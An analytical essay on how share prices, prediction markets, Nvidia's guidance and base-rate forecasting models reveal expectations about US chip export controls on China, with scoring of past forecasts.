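| News | Nvidia | Chinese AI chip designers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington permits more sales | Up | Down |
| Beijing discourages purchases from Nvidia | Down | Up |
| Demand for AI computing grows | Up | Up |
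| Investors fear a wider trade war | Down | Down |

By the morning of 12 August 2025, for example, Beijing had told more than a dozen firms to stop buying the H20. That day Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, rose 20%, the most its exchange allows in one day. Nvidia gained 0.6% while the S&P 500 gained 1.1%, an abnormal return of about −1.1% with a β of 1.5. That return alone would be indistinguishable from ordinary noise, but Cambricon's rise makes it more credible that investors were reacting to Beijing's instruction.

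Cambricon's shares reacted much more strongly because the company sells almost entirely in China, whereas Nvidia earns most of its money elsewhere. Shanghai also opens during the American evening, so it often holds the first regular session after news that breaks when US trading has ended. Both Nvidia's H20 post and Trump's H200 post came after the US close.

Nvidia's shares and those of Chinese chipmakers may not move in opposite directions, though. Chinese chipmakers' shares also respond to subsidies and procurement orders at home, and an American rule can hurt these companies directly if it restricts manufacturing equipment or access to the Taiwanese factories that make their chips. The daily limit on price moves can also spread the reaction to one piece of news over several days. The shares of designers such as Cambricon are therefore more useful for checking the direction of a move than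 for estimating a probability.

### November 2026: too much news at once

Nvidia's shares moved more in November 2026 than in any of the earlier cases, but these moves are the weakest evidence about export policy. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) charts a fall of 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, compared with 11.6% for the S&P 500 and 17.9% for the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies. Even with a β of 2, the wider market explains only about 23 percentage points of Nvidia's fall. The remaining 24 points include the effects of every problem particular to Nvidia and to AI companies in general.

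| Date | Nvidia's return | News about China or export controls | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Nov | −4.3% | Fears that the chief executive's affair had a link to Chinese espionage | Possible departure of Jensen Huang |
| 10 Nov | More than −6% during the day | Report that at least $7.5 billion of chips reached Chinese firms | Scandal continues |
| 17 Nov, after trading | No separate figure | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips | Quarterly results; report of a securities investigation |
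| 20 Nov | −14.0% | Remote-access rule in force since the previous day | Report that the investigation concerns accounting; wider fall in technology shares |
| 23 Nov | About +31% | Board calls Huang's return no risk to national security | Huang returns |
| 24–25 Nov | About −10% in total | | Renewed selling of technology shares |
| 27 Nov | Almost +1% | Report of Blackwell chips in Shanghai | S&P 500 gains 1.6% |

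The Business Times' *Nvidia heads for US$470 billion two-day wipeout as CEO affair fallout deepens* (2026) shows why the first two days are difficult to classify. It cites a report by The Information that Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, an alleged Chinese spy, had helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach Chinese firms. That report made it more likely both that he would lose his job and that Washington would tighten the rules.

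Nvidia disclosed its halt on an earnings call on 17 November, so its next share price move would have reflected the halt, the results and the forecast for the following quarter together. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that day that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was investigating Nvidia. The shares fell to $125.53 on 20 November, completing Nvidia's worst week since the 2008 financial crisis. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, attributes that fall to a Reuters report, published after the *Journal*'s, that the SEC was examining accounting issues. The remote-access rule came out and took effect around the same time, so it may have contributed, but nobody can measure how much from the weekly return.

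Other causes affected the whole market. The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reports fears of high interest rates and of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' election victory. The economist Julia Coronado blamed interest rates, the Huang scandal, the election and cybersecurity problems caused by AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026).

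### Using the contracts on Huang to separate the causes

For once, a busy contract covered one of the causes. Polymarket's price on Huang as the next chief executive rose from 11% on the evening of 22 November to 97% after Nvidia announced his return. If nothing else had changed, the effect of going from no chance of his return to certainty would have been:

31% / 0.86 = 36% of Nvidia's share price

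The start of the crisis gives a similar figure. On 9 November, traders put the chance that Nvidia would announce his departure by the end of the year at 16%. If that chance was close to zero before the scandal, the day's 4.3% fall implies an effect of 4.3/0.16, or 27%.

The news about Huang probably also changed what investors believed about export controls, since one man is unlikely to account for a third of the value of a company worth trillions of dollars. The analyst Gil Luria told Bloomberg Businessweek that the reinstatement eased fears about a messy succession and about improper sales that had reached China. He took the government's support as a sign that investigators had found no hard evidence of wrongdoing. But the government blacklisted Megaspeed, the cloud company Alice Huang used to run, on the same day, so the news about enforcement was not all good.

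Subtracting the market's return doesn't solve this problem either. 24/7 Wall St. shows the S&P 500 up 4.4% on 23 November. Much of that rise came from Nvidia and from other AI companies whose shares investors bought because Huang had returned.

### The Blackwell chips in Shanghai

On 27 November Bloomberg reported that restricted Blackwell systems had reached a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Rises 4.7% as Shanghai Filings Renew Export Questions* (2026) reports that Chinese records list a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a $14 million loan. Another record lists a GB200 server at the same site. According to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026), Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Shuoyao, the company that pledged the rack, described its relationship with Megaspeed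 as ordinary commercial cooperation.

trend.at's *US-Börsen erholen sich am verkürzten Handelstag* (2026), a report on the Austrian business site, says that Nvidia was down by nearly 3% at one point that day but closed almost 1% higher. Nvidia's earlier moves that week imply a starting price of about $148 and a market value of about $3.6 trillion, so a 3% fall is $108 billion. The closing price doesn't support the figure in circulation of a $200 billion loss that day, which would have required a fall of about 5.5%.

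The $200 billion figure could still describe part of the day. EconoTimes reported Nvidia up 4.7% before regular trading. *Nvidia-Blackwell-Chips tauchen in China-Standort auf* (2026) reports a drop of just over $3, or about 2%, within half an hour as news of the find spread. *Nasdaq Leads U.S. Stocks Higher After Thanksgiving; Nvidia Adds 1.6%* (2026), from EconoTimes, puts the gain at 1.6% around the opening. A move from a 4.7% gain to a 3% loss is a swing of almost $280 billion, so comparing two well-chosen moments could easily show a $200 billion loss.

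The time at which the share price is measured also explains two contradictory headlines, each accurate for a few hours at most. EconoTimes wrote that Nvidia rose as the records emerged, while the news agency dpa-AFX, in *Nvidia schwach nach Bericht zu entdeckten KI-Chips in China* (2026), wrote that investors were selling because of them.

Nvidia closed up about 0.9% on a day when the S&P 500 gained 1.6%. The abnormal return was −0.7% with a β of 1 and −2.3% with a β of 2, or a loss of $25 billion to $83 billion. Trading was thin because the market closed early after Thanksgiving, and Nvidia had moved by 31% on a single day that week, so an abnormal fall of 1% or 2% could easily have been chance. A few days later the shares fell 3% when Huang acknowledged reports of smuggling into China, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Shares Fall 3%* (2026). Investors may therefore have cared about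 the issue more than the close on 27 November suggests.

### What 250 events show that one cannot

Studying many companies at once gives a clearer result. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues examined what happened to American suppliers when BIS restricted exports to their Chinese customers. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to its lists and matched them to a database of suppliers and customers. Their stock market sample has 156 affected suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022.

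For each event, they estimated abnormal returns from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after it. Their main models adjust for the wider market and for patterns in the returns of small companies and cheaply valued ones, and one version also adjusts for profitability and investment. The suppliers' shares had an abnormal return of −2.5%, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

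Crosignani and colleagues found no abnormal returns in the 10 days before the announcements, and prices fell quickly afterward. Investors therefore do not seem, on average, to have anticipated the restrictions in that period. Some may have expected them months earlier, which a 10-day window would miss.

The average is informative because unrelated news tends to cancel out. Suppose that a supplier's abnormal return over such a window typically varies by 10 percentage points for reasons unrelated to export controls. A fall of 2.5% would then be invisible in a single event. Across 250 independent events, the uncertainty shrinks to:

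10 / √250 = 0.6 percentage points

The fall is now about four times the uncertainty. The real events are not fully independent, because several suppliers can share a customer, but the principle still applies.

The same design would be hard to apply to Nvidia in 2025. The study kept events for any one supplier at least six months apart to avoid mixing their effects, but Nvidia's licence requirement, the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 assurance and the revenue share all came within four months. The restrictions in the study also covered named customers, whereas the Nvidia decisions covered whole classes of chips, so the 2.5% average can't be applied to them directly. No event study of the 2025 or 2026 chip decisions was found.

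The results on customers help explain why a ban might cost a supplier more than the sales it directly prohibits. After a restriction, suppliers ended relationships with other Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They did not replace these customers elsewhere within three years. An investor who knew this could reasonably have sold more Nvidia shares in April 2025 than the loss of H20 revenue alone justified.

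### How small a change each price can show

Nvidia's shares have an advantage over the prediction markets because much more money is traded in them. A trader who learned in May 2026 that Beijing would admit the H200 could have made several hundred dollars on Kalshi before running out of contracts to buy. If the news raised Nvidia's share price by 4%, a $10 million position in the shares would have earned $400,000. People with good information about chip policy therefore have a much stronger reason to trade the shares, and large funds can pay analysts to look for it.

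But a share price can register only a large change in the chance of one decision. Suppose that Nvidia's shares ordinarily vary by 2% a day after adjusting for the market. A common statistical standard would require a move of about twice that, or 4%, before ruling out chance. If Chinese sales are worth 13% of the company, as the $360 billion estimate for April implies, the probability of losing them has to change by:

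4 / 13 = 31 percentage points

If those sales are worth 5% of the company, the required change is 80 percentage points. A leak that raises the chance of a ban from 10% to 30% could be extremely important to a supplier without detectably moving Nvidia's share price. In a month like November 2026, when daily moves were much larger, even a complete surprise might be undetectable.

Polymarket's May 2026 contract on relief for China had a 2-cent spread, which is narrow enough to show a change of a few points. Reading its price also doesn't require an estimate of what Chinese sales are worth. The chip-law contracts with spreads of 44 and 70 cents could not have shown even the 20-point change in this example.

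On 10 August 2026 Nvidia's shares were down 3.1% shortly before 1 p.m., a loss of about $170 billion in market value. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Drops 3.1% to $217 as Washington Eyes China AI Chip Access* (2026) attributes the fall to a US review of how Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. BIS restricted that use three months later in its remote-access rule, so the fall may have been an early warning. But the article gives no evidence that the review caused the fall, and it says the shares "settled" at $217 although three hours of trading remained. A liquid prediction-market contract on such a rule would have shown whether traders thought it had become more likely.

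### Nvidia's own forecasts

Each quarter Nvidia gives investors a revenue forecast for the next quarter, called guidance, and has to decide whether to include sales to China. Nvidia knows more than any other company about its orders and licence applications.

In May 2025 Nvidia left about $8 billion of H20 sales out of its guidance for the quarter ending 27 July. Despite the July reversal, it sold none to customers in China that quarter. In August it again assumed none for the following quarter, although it had called sales of $2 billion to $5 billion possible. Sales came to about $50 million, so the formal guidance was almost exactly right, while the midpoint of the possible range was about $3.45 billion too high.

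On this measure Nvidia's guidance did better than its share price, which had risen sharply on the July assurance. The comparison favours the guidance, though, because it covered only a few months, while the share price reflects many years of possible sales. If Nvidia sees a 30% chance of $3 billion in Chinese sales, its expected sales there are $900 million, but it may still leave China out of its guidance because investors will punish a shortfall more than they reward a surprise. Readers therefore can't infer a probability of sales from the omission.

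Always assuming zero would eventually have failed, because it would have missed the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia again left these products out of its guidance for the next quarter, and AsiaOne reports that it had no current plans for further shipments. This time the guidance partly reflects Nvidia's own plans, so if no licensed chips reach China by January, the forecast will have been correct largely because Nvidia chose not to ship them.

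## Scoring the forecasts against a simple baseline

For two quarters in 2025, a forecast that Nvidia would sell no H20 chips in China would have been almost exactly right. Simple rules like this can be accurate for a while, so a prediction market has to beat them over many questions to show skill.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², compares the stated probability *p* with an outcome *o* of 1 or 0. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

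log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

As with the Brier score, lower is better and 0 is perfect. A 50% forecast always gets a log score of 0.69.

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. The RAND forecasters gave the Netherlands a 12% chance of joining the American chip controls, which it later did, so they received a Brier score of 0.77 and a log score of 2.12. At 1%, they would have received 0.98 and 4.61. A forecaster who said 0% would have received the maximum Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares that forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

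The log score suits decisions that pass through several stages. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a licence, 40% to Beijing's permission if the licence is granted, and 80% to a shipment if both are granted, and all three happen. The log scores are 0.11, 0.92 and 0.22, which add up to 1.25. A single forecast of 29% for the shipment gets the same score, so splitting the question into stages doesn't change the forecaster's total, as it can with Brier scores.

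The log score for a multiple-choice question depends only on the probability given to the correct answer. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject* (2020), the crowd gave a 64% chance that zero companies would face new controls in 2021, which proved correct. The log score for that forecast is 0.45. The full Brier score also depends on how the crowd divided the other 36%.

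Few forecasts of chip policy can be dated to just before the first credible sign of a decision or just before its announcement. These three come closest:

| Forecast | Cut-off date | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump keeps the Diffusion Rule through July 2025 | Probably before the first sign | 66% | No | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| An H200 reaches mainland China in 2026 | Before the first sign | 65% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.43 |
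| H20 sales are blocked at the end of August 2025 | Before the announcement | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |

No question has a dated probability for both cut-offs. The cut-offs also exist only for decisions that the government made, because they count back from a leak or announcement. Scoring forecasts only at these dates would therefore ignore every correct forecast of no change.

### Why a score needs a baseline

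Someone who forecasts rain every day at its historical frequency *f* will have an average Brier score of *f*(1 − *f*). That is 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 in a town where it rains on one day in ten. A weather forecaster who scores 0.09 is therefore much better than this baseline in the first town, but only matches it in the second. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls someone who always forecasts the historical frequency a "base rate judge".

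Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same question. This is rarely possible for chip policy forecasts on different sites, because each site wrote its own questions.

Thirteen Yes-or-No questions on chip controls have a known probability and a known or apparent outcome. The oldest dates from 2020, when the first Trump administration was considering adding the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd put the chance at 18%. The question resolved No because BIS didn't add SMIC until that December, after the question's deadline.

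| Question | Earliest known probability | Latest known probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC joins the Entity List | 18% | 18% | No |
| Japan joins the American chip controls | 51% | 51% | Yes |
| The Netherlands joins them | 12% | 12% | Yes |
| New controls on the A800 take effect by 10 November 2023 | 10% | 10% | No |
| Limits on Chinese developers' use of US cloud computing by the end of 2024 | 1% | 1% | No |
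| Trump keeps the Diffusion Rule | 66% | 3% | No |
| New AI export controls in 2025 | 55% | 5% | No |
| H20 sales are blocked at the end of August 2025 | 20% | 10% | No |
| TSMC may not sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in 2025 | 53% | 3% | No |
| Nvidia may sell the B200 to China by the end of 2025 | 8% | 8% | No |
| Nvidia may sell any Blackwell chip to China before May 2026 | 35% | 11% | No |
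| Trump announces relief for China by 22 May 2026 | 10% | 0.1% | No |
| An H200 reaches mainland China in 2026 | 7% | 65% | Yes |

Three of the thirteen resolved Yes, so a base rate judge would have answered 23% every time.

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known probability | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Latest known probability | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Always 23% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
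| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The crowds' earliest known forecasts score worse than the base rate judge's, but their latest ones score better. Much of the improvement came from deadlines approaching without anything having happened. The earliest forecasts do slightly better than a constant 50% on the Brier score but slightly worse on the log score, which penalizes the 7% forecast for the H200 and the 12% forecast for the Netherlands more heavily. Those two forecasts account for just over half of the earliest forecasts' total Brier score.

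The comparison slightly favors the base rate judge, because nobody could have known the 23% figure in advance. A fair baseline must use only information that forecasters had at the time.

### How often chip policy changes direction

One source of such information is the rate of past changes. Suppose that changes arrive independently at an average rate of *r* a month. If *t* months are divided into *n* short periods, the chance of no change in any one of them is about 1 − *rt*/*n*. The chance of no change in all of them is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rt*) as the periods get shorter. So:

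P(at least one change in *t* months) = 1 − exp(−*rt*)

Deciding what to count is harder. The narrowest definition covers only switches between tightening and loosening. A broader one covers every reversal, when the government undoes or contradicts its own recent policy or its predecessor's. The broadest covers every major decision, including those that continued in the same direction.

| Decision after October 2022 | Direction | Switch | Reversal | Major decision |
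|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023: controls on the A800 and H800 | Tighter | No | No | Yes |
| Dec 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter | No | No | Yes |
| Jan 2025: AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | No | No | Yes |
| Apr 2025: H20 licence requirement | Tighter | No | No | Yes |
| May 2025: rescission of the Diffusion Rule announced | Looser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jul 2025: assurance on H20 licences | Looser | No | Yes | Yes |
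| Dec 2025: H200 approval | Looser | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nov 2026: remote-access rule | Tighter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total under Biden (27.5 months)** | | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total under Trump (22.5 months)** | | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Several entries in the table are debatable. The H20 requirement could count as a reversal because earlier rules had allowed the chip, but by the same reasoning so could the controls on the A800. The table counts the H200 approval and the January 2026 rule that put it into effect as one decision. It omits the 15% revenue share, which set the terms of a reversal and, as Fortune reported, never became a regulation.

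Counting the decisions on chip-design software would make a bigger difference, raising the number of switches under Trump from two to four. According to Fortune (2025), the administration stopped companies such as Synopsys from selling this software to China without a licence within weeks of announcing the end of the Diffusion Rule. It lifted the curbs that summer.

The H20 and H200 decisions may have had a common cause. Rhodium Group wrote in 2025 that the H20 reversal might be either a shallow transaction or a lasting shift in policy. If it was a lasting shift, the H200 approval partly resulted from it and should not count as a separate surprise.

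The next table shows the chance of at least one change under each definition.

| What counts | Period used for the rate | Rate per month | Within 3 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | Both administrations | 0.040 | 11% | 38% |
| Switches | Trump only | 0.089 | 23% | 66% |
| Reversals | Both administrations | 0.080 | 21% | 62% |
| Reversals | Trump only | 0.178 | 41% | 88% |
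| Major decisions | Both administrations | 0.160 | 38% | 85% |
| Major decisions | Trump only | 0.222 | 49% | 93% |

For reversals under Trump, for example, the rate is 4/22.5 = 0.178 a month, and 1 − exp(−0.178 × 3) = 41%.

The rate from before 2025 probably no longer applies. If four reversals had occurred at random times during the 50 months, the chance of all four falling in Trump's 22.5 months would be (22.5/50)⁴, or 4%. With only two switches, the same calculation gives 20%, which is weak evidence of a difference between the administrations.

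The rate varies even within one presidency. Two of Biden's three tightenings came in the last seven weeks of his term. The second Trump administration made three reversals in 2025 and only one in the first eleven months of 2026. A rate based on the past year alone gives a probability of about 22% for the next three months. Someone forecasting in December 2026 could reasonably start between 20% and 40%.

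### Testing the baseline on past questions

The RAND question on new controls in 2025 allows a fair test because its crowd forecast is known for three dates. BIS issued three broad tightenings in the 31 months between October 2022 and 9 May 2025, or 0.097 a month. This count excludes the H20 requirement, which applied to one company. With 7.8 months left on the question, the baseline probability was 1 − exp(−0.097 × 7.8) = 53%. The baselines for later dates use a longer history and a shorter remaining period.

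| Date in 2025 | Crowd | Baseline | Crowd's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | 55% | 53% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 31 July | 56% | 36% | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 11 December | 10% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The baseline beat the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd on all three dates, although it used no news about the administration's plans. But the three dates belong to one question, so this counts as one win.

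The Diffusion Rule gives the opposite result. At the start of May 2025, nobody had reversed a chip control since October 2022. A count of zero would imply a 0% chance of reversal, which is too confident for such a short history. A common correction is to add half an event, which gives a rate of 0.5 reversals in 31 months, or 0.016 a month. At that rate, the rule had about a 95% chance of surviving through the end of July, for a Brier score of 0.90. Manifold's traders gave it a 66% chance and scored 0.44. They knew that a new president had taken office, which the baseline did not take into account.

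The rate for all reversals is also too high for a question about one chip. On 7 February 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance of permission for a Blackwell chip before May at 11%. The administration had loosened controls three times in the previous 12.6 months, which implies a 47% chance of another loosening before May. But none of those three covered Blackwell. If we assume that one loosening in four would, the rate falls to a quarter and the chance to 15%, close to the traders' 11%.

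### Adjusting for leaks, summits and lobbying

A forecast should move less from the baseline in response to news when similar news has more often proved to be a false alarm.

| Signal | Decisions that followed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | October 2023 controls; end of the Diffusion Rule; cap on H200 sales | Hold on H20 controls (April 2025); final rule that BIS withdrew (March 2026); H200 shipments by mid-February 2026 |
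| Scheduled summit | None soon afterwards | October 2025; May 2026 |
| Lobbying by Nvidia | H20 assurance; H200 approval | Mar-a-Lago dinner (April 2025); B30A (autumn 2025) |
| Compliance deadline | End of the Diffusion Rule | None found |
| Trade negotiation | H20 assurance | October 2025 truce |

Leaks about what officials were drafting were useful but far from certain. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) appeared on 2 March, and by mid-May Washington had cleared about ten buyers on those terms. Leaks about deliveries were less reliable. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia prepares shipment of 82,000 AI GPUs to China* relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia planned to deliver up to 80,000 H200s by mid-February. The plan depended on Beijing's approval, and Nvidia had sold none by 24 February. The table probably leaves out many false alarms,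 since leaks that come to nothing attract little attention.

Summits have been poor predictors of chip approvals. Before meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025, Trump said they would discuss Blackwell chips, and afterwards he said they had not, according to Fortune. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, added that he did not think such sales were "on the table right now". A better clue came that week, when Huang said Nvidia had not applied for permission to sell the chips.

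Trump approved the H200 chip 39 days after that meeting. This would count as a success for a forecaster allowing two months for a summit to produce results, but not for one allowing two weeks, so anyone testing a signal has to choose the period before looking at the outcomes.

Polymarket's contract on relief for China covered Trump's next meeting with Xi, in May 2026. The administration had loosened controls three times in 16 months, or 0.19 a month, so the baseline for the five days left on 18 May was:

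1 − exp(−0.19 × 5/30) = 3%

Traders were paying 10 cents for Yes. By the end, Yes was selling for between 0.1 and 2.2 cents, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades, and 385 people had traded about $41,000. The traders seem to have overestimated the summit's importance, although the contract also counted minor exemptions, which the baseline leaves out. Summits may have more effect on whether controls are tightened, since BIS reportedly held back new controls on China during the 2025 tariff talks.

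Lobbying is hard to use in forecasting because there is so much of it. Adamson and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the government was considering the B30A after Nvidia had lobbied for it, and within two weeks the White House had blocked the chip. In August, Huang had called selling Blackwell in China "a real possibility", but a chief executive has commercial reasons to sound hopeful whether or not sales are likely. Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* lists his remark as a reason to raise the forecast.

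The compliance deadline put pressure on the administration to decide, and the administration decided by then, but this is only one case. BIS's own target date for the formal rescission created no such pressure, and BIS missed it.

Political opposition can mislead forecasters in the other direction. The historian Chris Miller told Fortune (2025) that the backlash against the H20 deal would probably discourage further weakening of the controls. Less than four months later, Trump approved a much more powerful chip for export to China.

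To adjust the baseline for a signal, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the signal's likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears before a change divided by how often it appears when no change follows. Under Trump, the chance of a reversal in any one month is about 16%, or odds of 0.19. If Huang lobbies the White House before 75% of reversals and in 50% of months when no reversal follows, the ratio is 1.5 and the chance rises only to 23%. If a detailed leak is eight times as likely before a reversal as when no reversal follows, the chance rises to 61%. These ratios are illustrative, since there are too few cases to estimate them well. A forecaster also should not multiply the ratios for a summit, a trade negotiation and a lobbying visit in the same week, because all three may reflect the same talks.

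### How many questions would be enough

A low forecast of something that happened is weak evidence against the forecaster. Suppose one person gave the Netherlands a 12% chance of joining the controls, another gave it 40%, and the Netherlands then joined. That outcome favours the second forecaster by 40 to 12. An official who had trusted both equally should now think it 77% likely that the second is the better guide, with a 23% chance that the first is better and was unlucky.

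MacKay's formulas show how many questions it takes to reduce that room. Suppose that a good forecaster always states the true probability, and that the baseline typically differs from it by *δ*. On average, the good forecaster's Brier score will be better by *δ*². Luck makes the measured difference vary, with a standard deviation of at most *δ*/√*N* over *N* independent questions. For the expected lead to reach two standard deviations, the usual test of significance:

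*δ*² = 2*δ*/√*N*, so *N* = 4/*δ*²

Even then, the good forecaster would fail the test about half the time. To pass about five times in six, the forecaster needs an expected lead of three standard deviations, which requires 9/*δ*² questions.

| Typical gap between forecaster and baseline | Questions for an even chance of passing | Questions for about a five-in-six chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 3,600 |
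| 10 points | 400 | 900 |
| 20 points | 100 | 225 |
| 30 points | 44 | 100 |

Other estimates are in the same range. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, compares a perfect forecaster with others whose probabilities contain random errors. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect one 24% of the time. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. MacKay won a 64-match World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 and attributed the win to luck, since a convincing margin would have been about 0.02.

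The chip record has only thirteen questions, far too few to rule out luck as the reason for the gaps between the crowds and the base rate judge. The crowds' earliest forecasts trail the judge by 0.06, about one standard deviation on MacKay's formula, and their latest forecasts lead by 0.08, about one and a half standard deviations.

The thirteen questions are not independent either. The same diplomatic campaign decided the answers for Japan and the Netherlands, and permission to sell the B200 in 2025 would have settled two Manifold questions. If *N* questions come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. If the questions came in pairs with a correlation of 0.6, thirteen would be equivalent to about eight independent ones.

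The sample is also selective. The A800 and SMIC questions both followed public talk of the controls, by a Defense Department official in the SMIC case. The share of such questions that resolve Yes is therefore a poor guide to how often policy changes in general.

Sites have produced about two usable questions a year since 2020. At that pace it would take nearly 50 years to collect 100. Writing more questions about each decision would shorten the wait only slightly, because the forecasts on them would tend to be right or wrong together.
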